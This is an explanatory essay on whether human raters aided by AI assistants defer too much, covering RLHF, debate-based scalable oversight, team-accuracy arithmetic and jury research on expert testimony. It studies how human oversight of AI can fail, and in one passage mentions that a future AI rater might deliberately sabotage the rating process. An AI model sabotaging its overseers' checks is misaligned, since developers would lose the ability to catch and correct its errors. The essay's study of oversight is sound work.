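# Will AI-assisted human adjudicators defer too much to their assistants?

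## When reliance on an AI assistant becomes too much

Companies that build AI systems employ people to judge what those systems produce, and increasingly give these people a second AI to help. A person may follow the second AI into a mistake they would have avoided alone, which researchers call over-reliance. The opposite fault, under-reliance, is rejecting good advice. The problem is difficult largely because reducing one tends to increase the other.

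*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which paid online workers judged whether single sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. Some of them also saw the output of a second AI, which had split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached an overall verdict. That AI judged 87.7% of the 1,918 test sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for raters working alone. A rater who disagrees with the AI's verdict therefore has good reason to wonder which of them is mistaken, and often has no easy way to find out.

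The rater here is the adjudicator, the person who gives the final verdict, as jurors and judges do in court. The second AI is the assistant, and the chatbot is the overseen system.

### Why developers want a human verdict

Developers feed verdicts like the rater's back into the overseen system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the safety plans of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. After its initial training on text, a language model often does not behave as its developers want, and for many tasks no algorithm can check whether an answer is good. Developers have people rate the model's outputs rather than write example answers, because rating is quicker and cheaper and because a comparison between two answers provides information that a single written example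 lacks. The developers then train a separate "reward model" to predict the ratings, and adjust the language model until its outputs score well with the reward model. If raters regularly approve a certain kind of mistake, training rewards the language model for making it. Developers also use human verdicts to evaluate finished models and to monitor them.

Human rating works only while the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need so long to verify one that a single verdict would be prohibitively expensive. If an assistant trained to find flaws points to a few lines, the lawyer can instead decide whether those lines defeat what the client wanted.

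Scalable oversight methods aim to let judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. (Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest merely checking many outputs.) In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, usually one the experimenter has assigned. When a person gives the verdict, these methods depend on that person still doing some of the judging. Shah and colleagues worry that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer, which would leave little reason to have a rater.

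### What counts as over-reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so someone may rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, that used people's behaviour to measure whether they relied on AI advice appropriately. It finds no consensus among the experiments on how to measure this.

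Over-reliance here means following the assistant when it is wrong and the adjudicator alone would have done better. This definition is stricter than the simplest one, which counts every piece of wrong advice a person accepts. It is also more useful, because a rater who would have misjudged the sentence anyway does no worse by agreeing with a mistaken assistant. Jain and colleagues therefore look at the sentences their assistant got wrong, and count over-reliance only where assisted raters did worse on them than unassisted raters. Under-reliance is rejecting the assistant when it is right.

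An adjudicator is rubber-stamping if, over many cases, they accept advice at the same high rate whether it is right or wrong. They may read every word, but their reading does not affect which advice they accept. Calibrated scrutiny means accepting right advice much more often than wrong advice.

Automation bias is one possible cause of over-reliance. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) describe it as a tendency to assume that a machine's answers are right and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts them. They expect inappropriate deference to be more likely when evaluators believe that the system knows more than they do. But a rater can also defer for good reason. If the assistant has been right nine times out of ten and checking takes half an hour, accepting its verdict may be a sensible use of the rater's time.

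### The arithmetic of a two-member team

Three numbers determine how well an adjudicator and an assistant do together on a yes-or-no task: the assistant's accuracy (a), the share of its right advice that the adjudicator accepts (fR), and the share of its wrong advice that the adjudicator accepts (fW).

The final verdict can come out right in two ways. Either the assistant is right and the adjudicator accepts, which happens in a·fR of all cases, or the assistant is wrong and the adjudicator rejects, which happens in (1 − a)(1 − fW) of them. With only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one means giving the right one. Adding the two:

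team accuracy = a·fR + (1 − a)(1 − fW)

Under pure deference, an adjudicator accepts everything, so fR = fW = 1 and the formula reduces to a. An adjudicator adds accuracy only by being right more often than that.

Suppose the assistant gives verdicts on 1,000 sentences and gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The rater accepts 95% of the right verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones, so she rejects 45 of the right verdicts and catches 30 of the 100 wrong ones. Together they get 855 + 30 = 885 sentences right, or 88.5%, which is worse than the 90% they would get if she accepted every verdict unread. If she accepted 98% of the right verdicts and still caught 30 of the wrong ones, she would reject only 18 right verdicts, and together they would get 882 + 30 = 912 sentences right, or 91.2%.

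The break-even condition follows directly. The team beats the assistant alone when the errors caught outnumber the right verdicts thrown away:

(1 − a)(1 − fW) > a(1 − fR), or equivalently (1 − fW)/(1 − fR) > a/(1 − a)

With a = 0.90 the right-hand side is 9, so the rater must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a right one. If she still catches 30% of errors, she is six times as likely at fR = 0.95 and fifteen times at 0.98, and she breaks even at about 0.967. The required ratio rises steeply as assistants improve, so her contribution can turn negative even if her checking gets no worse. With an assistant that is right 99% of the time, the ratio must exceed 99, and a rater who catches 30% of errors breaks even when she rejects only about three right verdicts in a thousand.

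People working with an AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments that found this on average.

### Lost accuracy and uncaught errors

The rater who scores 88.5% defers too little if the goal is accuracy, since she would have done better by accepting every verdict. But she also approves 70 of the assistant's 100 wrong verdicts, which is far too much deference if the goal is to catch errors. "Defers too much" can refer to either standard, and the table shows how sharply the two can conflict when the assistant is right 90% of the time.

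| Adjudicator's behaviour | fR | fW | Team accuracy | Assistant's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90.0% | 0% |
| Rejects 5% of advice at random | 0.95 | 0.95 | 86.0% | 5% |
| Checks, with some needless rejections | 0.95 | 0.70 | 88.5% | 30% |
| Checks, with few needless rejections | 0.98 | 0.70 | 91.2% | 30% |
| Checks under a general warning | 0.85 | 0.60 | 80.5% | 40% |
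| Answers what she knows, defers on the rest | 1.00 | 0.70 | 93.0% | 30% |

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people shown more detail about an AI's advice were more accurate but overrode less of its wrong advice. The 240 participants judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw its separate assessments of the car's photographs and specifications, with a written explanation. Accuracy was 61.8% with the overall advice alone and 66.9% with the full display, but participants overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice in the first group and only 35.4% in the second. Those with the full display agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy because it was usually right.

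The evidence that overrides fell is weaker than the evidence that accuracy rose. Differences in how people responded to wrong advice across the experiment's four displays were not statistically significant, but when the researchers pooled the groups, showing the separate assessments significantly lowered overrides, from 41.9% to 35.8%. Every group also scored well below the 75% it would have reached by accepting all the advice.

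Wrong final verdicts probably don't all do equal harm. If they did, accuracy would be the right measure, and the developer should stop using the rater at 88.5%. But a rater's needless rejections are likely to be scattered, whereas an assistant's errors may share a cause, and a system that trains on the verdicts can learn to produce the kind of answer the assistant wrongly passes. Jain and colleagues argue similarly that people and AI together may be harder to game than either alone, and add that a future AI rater might deliberately sabotage the process. In the worked example, the rater makes 45 needless rejections for 30 catches, so her checking is worth having if an uncaught error does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

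The last row of the table is the most misleading. This rater knows the answer to 30% of the questions, answers those herself and accepts the assistant's answers to the rest. If the assistant's errors are spread evenly across the questions, the team reaches 93% accuracy, which is better than pure deference. Yet she catches none of the assistant's errors on the other 70%, where oversight was supposed to help. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy explains part of the gains in an earlier experiment on people questioning a chatbot. The strategy helps less as the questions get harder. A rater who knows only 5% of the answers raises the team's accuracy to 90.5% and misses 95% of the errors. Recchia and colleagues therefore insist that researchers compare any oversight method with simple deference and check whether it still works on harder problems and with stronger models.

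### Sensitivity and scepticism

An obvious response to uncaught errors is to warn people about them, but warnings can also make people distrust good evidence. Psychologists who study juries encountered this problem decades ago. In *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, Penrod and Cutler (1989) asked what happens when an expert tells jurors about the weaknesses of eyewitness memory. One possibility is a sensitivity effect, in which jurors get better at separating strong evidence from weak. They discount a witness who saw a disguised robber and picked him from a biased line-up, but still believe a witness who had a good view and a fair line-up. The other possibility is a scepticism effect, in which jurors trust all eyewitnesses less, including the good ones.

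Several earlier experiments could not distinguish between the two explanations because they varied whether jurors heard an expert but not the quality of the eyewitness evidence. Jurors who heard the expert believed the witness less or convicted less often, which is consistent with either explanation. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to test both strong and weak evidence, each with and without the expert.

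*The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) used that design to test a detailed instruction that New Jersey's courts introduced in 2012 to teach jurors about memory and line-ups. Its 335 mock jurors watched a filmed murder trial. With a standard instruction, 23% convicted on a weak identification and 26% on a strong one. With the New Jersey instruction, the figures were 9% and 12%, so convictions fell by more than half while the gap between strong and weak evidence stayed at three percentage points.

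Training can make people more sensitive to the strength of testimony. Papailiou and colleagues also describe an experiment in which students read about a murder trial after seeing a 24-slide lesson on eyewitness evidence. Of these students, 55% convicted when the testimony was strong and 16% when it was weak. Among students given standard instructions, roughly 30% convicted in either case.

Scepticism can also be mistaken for knowledge. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* (Wise, Sartori and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey in which American defence attorneys scored 78% on a test about eyewitness memory and prosecutors scored 47%. The defence attorneys seem to have scored higher partly because they were readier to doubt eyewitnesses, which happened to lead them to the correct answers.

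The distinction applies almost unchanged to AI advice. A scepticism effect lowers fR and fW together, while a sensitivity effect widens the gap between them. In the table, the general warning lowers both rates by ten points. The rater catches 40% of the assistant's errors instead of 30%, but team accuracy falls from 88.5% to 80.5%. An experimenter who reported only the errors caught would call the warning a success.

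Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with telling signals from noise, offers a way to measure the two effects. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to split people's response to AI advice into discrimination, written d′, and a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting, written c. The standard formulas are d′ = z(fR) − z(fW) and c = −½[z(fR) + z(fW)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve and a negative c means a leaning towards acceptance. For the used-car figures, nearly all the change is in the leaning, with c going from −0.31 with the bare advice to −0.56 with the full display, while d′ goes from about 0.31 to 0.38. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between the losses from following an AI too often or too seldom and the losses from failing to tell one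 case from another.

People can also lean towards rejecting an AI's answer. Berger and colleagues looked at ten datasets, covering tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. When a person's first answer differed from the AI's and the AI was right, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time.

### Why courts are a useful source

Courts have long put lay people in the rater's position. Under the US federal rules, an expert may testify when specialised knowledge will help the jurors evaluate a fact, so jurors hear from experts on the matters they understand least. They must then decide how much weight to give an opinion they could not have produced themselves. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) quotes a note from 2000 in which the rule-makers favoured keeping the word "expert" out of the courtroom, for fear that "so-called experts" would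 overwhelm the jury. Since at least 1980, psychologists have staged mock trials in which they set the strength of the evidence and test whether the jurors notice it.

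## Three predictions about assisted human judges

Lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about whether lay people can weigh expert opinion sensibly, and the arguments about AI assistants are largely similar. Some writers expect adjudicators to approve whatever the assistant recommends. Others expect them to trust their own judgment too much and override good advice. A third group thinks adjudicators can do either, depending on what the assistant shows them and what the procedure requires them to do.

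### The case that adjudicators will rubber-stamp

The legal scholar Scott Brewer made a careful case against non-expert adjudicators in "Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process" (1998), which Dillon (2018) reconstructs step by step in *Expertise on Trial*. Brewer considers how jurors might decide between two scientists who contradict each other. He assumes the jurors cannot follow the science, so they cannot assess the scientists' claims directly. They could look for lapses in ordinary reasoning, such as self-contradiction, but few lapses are obvious enough for a layperson to spot, and mistakes inside a statistical analysis usually aren't. They could also go by how persuasive each scientist seems, but a persuasive manner has no particular connection with being right.

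The remaining option is to judge experts by their credentials, but a juror who doesn't know which credentials count must ask other experts, then work out which of those to trust, and so on without end. Dillon thinks this regress matters little in practice, because degrees, university posts and prestigious journals are good enough guides. The bigger difficulty is that opposing experts often have equally good credentials.

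Brewer concludes that when the experts are sincere and about equally well credentialed, a non-expert will on average choose between them no better than a coin toss would. He objects to the lack of justification rather than the inaccuracy. A court that tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red would be right about half the time, but even its correct verdicts would be illegitimate. He wants one person to wear "two hats", with both legal authority and enough scientific competence to judge the evidence.

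The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) was more hopeful. In *Experts*, he asked whether novices can make justified judgements about rival experts while remaining novices. He compared them with a juror who did not see a crime but can still find out whether a witness was there and how good her eyesight is. He suggested five things a novice could look at: who argues better, whether other experts agree, what people who assess experts think, who has an interest in the outcome, and whose track record is better.

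Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that using these signs well requires expertise that novices lack. A well-prepared debater will seem more convincing than an expert who debates badly. Agreement among experts counts for little if they copied one another, and only someone who knows the field can tell how much they depend on each other and whether they should. Levy grants that people use such signs and can gain knowledge from them, but thinks they use them to extend trust from sources they already rely on. The signs therefore help least when someone has no idea whom to trust.

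A rater with an AI assistant is often in the position of Brewer's juror. When the assistant flags a chatbot's sentence as false, two AI systems disagree, and the rater may be unable to assess either system's reasons. Her one advantage over the juror is that a developer can test the assistant on thousands of questions and tell her its score. But the score covers only questions whose answers somebody already knew, and scalable oversight is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

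Brewer's argument does not by itself predict rubber-stamping. It implies that people accept right and wrong advice at about the same rate (fR ≈ fW), and leaves open whether that rate is high or low. The cost of checking explains why it might be high. Suppose a check costs the rater c in time and effort, she finds a share d of the assistant's errors when she checks, and each uncaught error costs her L. Leaving aside any right verdicts she would wrongly reject, checking pays only if

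(1 − a) · d · L > c

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and a rater who checks its work catches 30% of its errors. Checking is then worthwhile for her only if L, her own loss from an uncaught error, is more than 33 times as bad for her as the effort of a check. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, L must be more than 333 times as bad. An online worker may lose nothing when a developer trains a model on her mistaken verdict, so deferring can be sensible for her even when it harms the developer.

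Jain and colleagues accept much of this and note that over-reliance often reflects a rational trade-off. On this account, a rater can rely too much on the assistant without being lazy or overly impressed by it. Telling her to be careful does not make the assistant less accurate or its answers easier to check, and it makes a mistake more serious for her only if somebody reviews her work.

Many government rules nonetheless rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents on the subject. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot do what any of these policies ask. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and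 then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. He thinks that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one and, quoting older research on automation, calls the overseer's job "an impossible task". Training can reduce automation bias but, on his reading of the evidence, cannot eliminate it. Explanations can increase people's trust in advice that is wrong.

Green also thinks ineffective oversight does harm, because it reassures the public about bad algorithms and shifts the blame for their errors. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the people operating it, and the police chief later blamed sloppy investigation. Rules against purely automated decisions can encourage rubber-stamping, since an agency can comply by adding a person who approves everything. Green would require agencies to produce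 evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit it for public review, before they adopt an algorithm.

His claim that evaluating is harder than predicting seems right for some tasks and wrong for others. A risk score that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years gives a judge almost nothing to inspect, and the true answer arrives too late to help. But a reader can look up a quotation much faster than she could have found it. Developers who rely on human verdicts are assuming that much of what they need to oversee is similarly easier to check than to produce.

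Green reports that American judges often override algorithmic recommendations, usually for the worse. More fundamentally, he argues that people are bad at telling when to defer. Someone with that fault can reject too many recommendations as easily as accept too many.

### The case that they will override good advice

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper to describe reluctance to use a machine's advice. They argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and may then avoid the algorithm even though it is more accurate. This is a problem for assistants that people use every day, because a rater who works with one for months will see it make mistakes, including some that she would never make herself. She will not notice many of its successes, because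 they come on questions where she could not have told a right answer from a wrong one.

People can also resist good advice without distrusting the machine. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky report a fact-checking experiment in which participants made too little use of an AI's predictions. The economists attribute this almost entirely to overconfidence, because participants gave about the right weight to the AI's predictions but too much to their own impressions.

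For example, an assistant whose estimates are reliable gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, but the rater has a hunch that it is false. Her hunches are right 65% of the time, and her mistakes have different causes from the assistant's. The assistant's estimate is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1. Her hunch should cut those odds by a factor of 65/35, to about 4.8 to 1, which is a probability of 83%, so she should still defer to the assistant.

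But suppose she believes that her hunches are right 95% of the time. She then divides the odds by 95/5, gets a probability of 32%, and overrides the assistant even though she fully believed its estimate. In this simple case, she will override the assistant whenever she thinks her own accuracy is higher than its stated confidence.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Evidence of the machine's accuracy should help people who distrust it, while people who overrate themselves need to learn how often they are wrong. Agarwal and colleagues note that their result contrasts sharply with earlier work, some of it by members of the same team, which blamed too little confidence in the AI. The right explanation may therefore vary by setting.

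Agarwal and colleagues also found that people made less effort when the AI was confident. So the same rater may be prone to both rubber-stamping and resistance. She can check less because she has an assistant and still give her own half-formed impression too much weight.

For those who expect resistance, the obvious remedy is to take some decisions away from people. The best policy in the fact-checking experiment let the AI decide the cases on which it was confident and passed the rest to humans, along with its estimate. This suits the economists' aim of getting as many verdicts right as possible. But it is less suited to catching the AI's errors, because no human would see the ones it made with confidence.

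Some overrides are also reasonable. Green points out that risk scores for defendants awaiting trial leave out considerations that a judge has to balance. A judge who overrides a score may therefore be pursuing an aim that its designers left out. But Green doubts that people can reliably combine an algorithm's advice with everything else that matters.

### The case that procedure decides

"The Common Law Theory of Experts" (1993), by the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller, distinguishes two ways a court can use an expert. The expert can educate the jurors until they can follow the reasoning, or the court can ask the jurors to defer to the expert's conclusion. In *Expertise and the Daubert Decision* (1994), Allen is optimistic about education. He writes that the deficits of judges and jurors "are not cognitive; they are informational". In his view, they can learn enough to reason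 about the point in dispute without mastering toxicology, and only the jury as a group has to understand it. He observes that some trials with no scientific questions also take months of instruction. In a complicated bank fraud case, courts expect the parties to explain the evidence until jurors can judge it for themselves.

Allen concedes that the real objection is cost. Some jurors would have to go to school, and a rich party could afford more teaching than a poor one.

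Allen agrees with Brewer that people who don't understand a field cannot choose intelligently between its experts. He adds that with a little more education, people who can choose intelligently could decide the matter themselves without needing to defer. He therefore thinks it irrational for a court to present two unexplained opinions and ask jurors to pick one. He treats deference and education as the ends of a spectrum, since jurors defer a little whenever they believe a witness.

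The distinction applies to AI assistants. Displaying a verdict and a confidence score encourages raters to defer, while displaying the passage that contradicts a chatbot's sentence gives them something to reason with. Jain and colleagues make almost the same distinction, reporting that raters relied too much on the AI when shown its labels, explanations and confidence, whereas showing only search results and evidence encouraged more appropriate trust. They consider improving human raters' reasoning a problem for human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines.

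This view is also compatible with the argument that people over-rely on assistants because checking takes effort. If that argument is right, a designer can reduce over-reliance by making checks easier, for instance by putting the relevant passage next to the claim. A designer can also require the rater to commit to an answer before she sees the assistant's. Green lists this requirement among the promising ideas. He considers it an open empirical question how far better design could help, although he doubts that it could fully solve the problem.

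Showing raters the evidence does not remove all deference, because the assistant still chooses which passages they see. Debate is meant to address this by letting an opposing AI supply what the first one left out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method in 2018. The debaters take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A dishonest debater has to defend every step of a false case, while an honest one needs to find only one bad step and can keep narrowing the dispute until the judge can check what remains.

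Irving and his colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who checks a single argument can settle problems in the class NP. If the same judge watches two perfect debaters, she can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. The result assumes perfect play and a judge who gets the last small step right. Levy's worry about skilled debaters applies wherever the dispute never reaches a step that the judge can check, because she can then only compare the debaters' performances.

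Another procedural answer is to accept deference but change whom people defer to. In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng (2022) argues that American courts ask judges and jurors to settle expert questions they are not competent to answer, and proposes that they defer to expert communities instead. Under this rule, as Caudill, Collins and Evans explain in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (2024), verdicts would have to follow the consensus of the relevant scientists, on the theory that laypeople can identify a consensus more easily than they can resolve a disagreement.

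Asking one AI the same question many times is not equivalent to asking many independent experts, because the answers all come from the same model. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking assistant sampled one model 50 times, took the majority verdict, and used the share of samples that agreed as a measure of confidence. That measure tracked accuracy fairly well. But if the model has a blind spot, all 50 samples may make the same mistake, and the rater will see near-perfect agreement.

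### Where the predictions disagree

The share of advice that people accept cannot show whether they defer too much, since a high rate could reflect blind deference or well-placed trust in a good assistant. The table lists more specific questions and the answers to expect under the strong form of each view.

| Question | If people rubber-stamp | If people resist | If procedure decides |
|---|---|---|---|
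| Do they assess the content of advice or its source? | The source, through credentials and manner | Neither very much, since their own first impression dominates | The content, once someone makes it understandable |
| Do they follow recommendations, and why? | Yes, because checking is difficult or not worth the effort | Often not, because they overrate themselves or have seen the system err | It depends on what they see and when they see it |
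| Do they use error rates? | Rarely, or only as a reason to accept everything | They overreact to visible errors and neglect their own | Yes, if someone explains what the rates mean |
| Does an opposing adviser help? | No, because they cannot tell which one is right | Not much, because they side with whichever agrees with them | Yes, if the dispute narrows to something they can check |
| Do training and design help? | A little, but automation bias survives | Yes, if people learn how often they are wrong | Yes, and design may matter more than effort |
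| Does evidence from courts apply to AI? | Largely, because the gap in knowledge is similar | Partly, because people may resist machines more than human experts | Only where the procedures are similar |

The most basic of these questions is whether adjudicators respond to the content of an expert's reasoning or only to her standing, because those who respond only to standing cannot notice when a trusted expert reasons badly. Researchers can test this directly by changing the quality of an expert's reasoning while keeping her credentials the same.

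## Do jurors and judges evaluate expert testimony or trust the expert?

Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish between weighing the content of testimony and relying on cues such as the speaker's credentials, confidence, or how technical he sounds. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) describes the two main theories. In the elaboration likelihood model, a listener takes either a "central" route through the content or a "peripheral" route through the cues. In the heuristic-systematic model, she can take both routes at once.

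Both theories predict that people examine content only when they are willing and able to. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) describes a 1981 experiment on willingness. Participants heard arguments for making university students take a comprehensive final exam. The researchers told some that the arguments came from a national commission on higher education and others that they came from a high-school class. Participants with nothing at stake were far more persuaded when they were told the source was the commission, while those with something at stake ignored the source and responded to the quality of the arguments.

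Jurors usually want to reach a fair verdict, so Cooper and colleagues expected them to be limited by ability rather than motivation. The distinction also matters for people who rate AI output, because paying a rater to check more carefully will not help if she cannot follow the assistant's reasoning.

### Credentials and difficult language

Cooper and colleagues showed 54 adults an hour-long film of a civil trial. A worker claimed that PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. His employer admitted exposing him to them, so the mock jurors only had to decide whether PCBs had caused his cancer. One scientist testified for each side.

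The researchers varied the credentials and language of the worker's expert. In some versions he had degrees from famous universities and 45 peer-reviewed articles, while in others he had studied at obscure colleges and published much less. He spoke either plainly, saying that PCBs caused liver disease in rats and mice, or technically, using words like "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions contained equivalent information. The employer's expert was always eminent and used technical language.

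| Worker's expert | Jurors who found for the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Better credentials made the expert much more convincing when his testimony was technical, but gave him no advantage when it was plain. In fact, he did slightly better with weaker credentials when he spoke plainly, though that difference was not statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues speculate that jurors expected an eminent scientist to sound complicated and were put off when he didn't.

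The two technical groups had only 12 and 16 jurors, so a few votes account for the gap between 91% and 64%. The jurors' probability estimates are therefore better evidence than their verdicts. Jurors in every group remembered the testimony well, answering about seven of ten factual questions correctly. Those who heard the technical expert seem to have remembered what he said without being able to judge whether he was right.

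Seeming knowledgeable may persuade jurors less than a strong CV does. *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015) reports an experiment in which 136 students watched a psychological expert testify that a convicted murderer would probably be violent again. When the expert seemed better informed, students liked him less and were no more likely to agree with him. But they rated even the less informed version as fairly knowledgeable (36 out of 50, against 40 for the better informed one), so the experiment doesn't show how jurors would treat an expert who seemed poorly informed.

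Cooper and colleagues showed that credentials can sway jurors. But neither experiment varied whether the expert's reasoning was sound, so neither tested whether jurors would miss a mistake in it.

### Which flaws jurors notice

To test whether jurors evaluate expert testimony, Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez planted mistakes in an expert's research in a 2009 study. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010) describes the design. Adults eligible for jury service considered a workplace harassment case in which the plaintiff's expert had studied whether sexualised advertisements change how men behave towards women. In the sound version of her study, men were randomly assigned to watch sexualised or ordinary advertisements and then talked to a female interviewer who did not know which they had seen.

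The other three versions each contained one flaw:

- **Missing control group:** every man watched the sexualised advertisements, so the expert had nobody to compare them with.
- **Confound:** one woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest, so any difference might have come from the interviewer.
- **Experimenter bias:** the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen and might have treated him accordingly.

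Jurors noticed only the missing control group. They rated that study and its expert lower than the sound version, but they rated the other two flawed studies about as highly as the sound one. None of the flaws changed their verdicts, not even the missing control group.

McAuliff and Duckworth got much the same result from 223 adults in California. A psychologist testified for a man accused of sexually abusing his stepdaughter, and described his own study of how suggestible child witnesses are. Again, only the missing control group lowered jurors' ratings of the research, and no flaw affected how credible they found the child. When the control group was missing, jurors thought the defendant more likely to be guilty if the study had been published in a journal, even though the expert was testifying for the defence. The researchers had instead expected jurors who could not spot the subtler flaws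 to rely on whether the study had been published.

People may catch missing control groups because many of them already know what a control group is for. The legal scholar Valerie Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, cites a national survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. But jurors sometimes miss even this flaw. In an earlier experiment by McAuliff and Kovera, a missing control group affected the judgements only of jurors who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera summarises the research as showing that jurors failed to recognise missing control groups, confounds and experimenter bias. The 2009 and 2010 results on missing control groups are more favourable to jurors than her summary suggests.

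Four experiments suggest that people can also recognise better research without giving it more weight (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026, *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*). Participants were given short criminal cases in which a defence lawyer cited a study casting doubt on a witness's memory. Each experiment had roughly 90 participants, who were members of the public in two experiments and people with doctorates in the other two.

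Members of the public and people with doctorates both trusted large studies more than small ones. In the first experiment with the public, average confidence in the findings was 52.5 out of 100 when the study had about ten participants and 68.4 when it had about a thousand. People with doctorates also trusted replications and meta-analyses, which pool many studies, more than single original studies, but the public did not, even though the researchers had explained the terms and required everyone to pass a comprehension test. Neither group placed more trust in preregistered studies, whose research plans are published in advance.

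None of these features changed how guilty participants thought the suspect was. People who, on average, found the research more reliable were no more inclined to think the suspects innocent. This may be partly because participants could believe that suggestive questioning distorts memory in general without knowing whether it had misled this particular witness. But jurors in the 2009 experiment also rated a flawed study lower and still reached the same verdicts. Researchers who want to know whether people scrutinise an AI assistant therefore need to look at people's final decisions, since a rater could think poorly of the assistant's explanation and still accept its verdict.

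### Judges and lawyers

American judges decide which experts a jury will hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess for themselves whether scientific evidence is reliable. It suggested they consider whether the theory can be tested and proved false, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether other scientists have reviewed the work, and whether the field generally accepts it.

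*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about these criteria. McAuliff and Duckworth report that only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% sufficiently understood error rates. Judges may find it harder to explain a concept to an interviewer than to apply it in a case. Still, few of them asked what the terms meant, and in a separate survey of three states, nearly 80% of judges said that expert testimony was rarely too technical for them.

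Judges' decisions don't suggest that they can detect flawed research either. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) asked Florida judges whether they would admit an expert's research in a harassment case, using the same kinds of flaw that they later tested on jurors. The judges admitted the sound study 17% of the time, the one without a control group 11%, the one with a confound 17%, and the one open to experimenter bias 24%. The differences were not statistically significant.

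Brewer's argument predicts this failure to tell good science from bad, but the judges rejected most of the evidence instead of accepting it uncritically. People who cannot tell the difference may distrust all scientific evidence.

Judges have also admitted weak evidence as readily as strong evidence. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarises two experiments by Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera (2019). In the first, 111 judges and 95 attorneys read about a psychologist who had tested a litigant's intelligence. She had either used a highly reliable test without knowing what result to expect, used the same test while expecting a particular result, or used a less reliable test. The judges admitted the weaker evidence at high rates, and the test's quality affected neither their decisions nor their ratings of it.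 Perhaps they trusted an intelligence test because it was more familiar than an experiment with advertisements.

The attorneys did a little better. They rated the less reliable test lower but did not notice the problem with a psychologist knowing what result to expect. Neither flaw affected whether they would ask the judge to exclude the evidence. In an earlier study of the harassment case, 95% of attorneys said they would try to exclude the opposing side's expert, whatever the quality of the research, so a judge can learn almost nothing about an expert from such an objection.

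### Opposing experts

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court relied on opposing evidence, cross-examination and the judge's instructions to protect jurors from any bad science the judge admitted.

Levett and Kovera (2008) tested the first of these safeguards, opposing expert testimony, with a written trial transcript. A defence expert described research that was either sound or flawed. Some jurors read no opposing testimony, some read an opposing expert's testimony that did not discuss the research methods, and some read testimony that did. If the safeguard worked, the opposing expert would reduce jurors' trust only in the flawed research.

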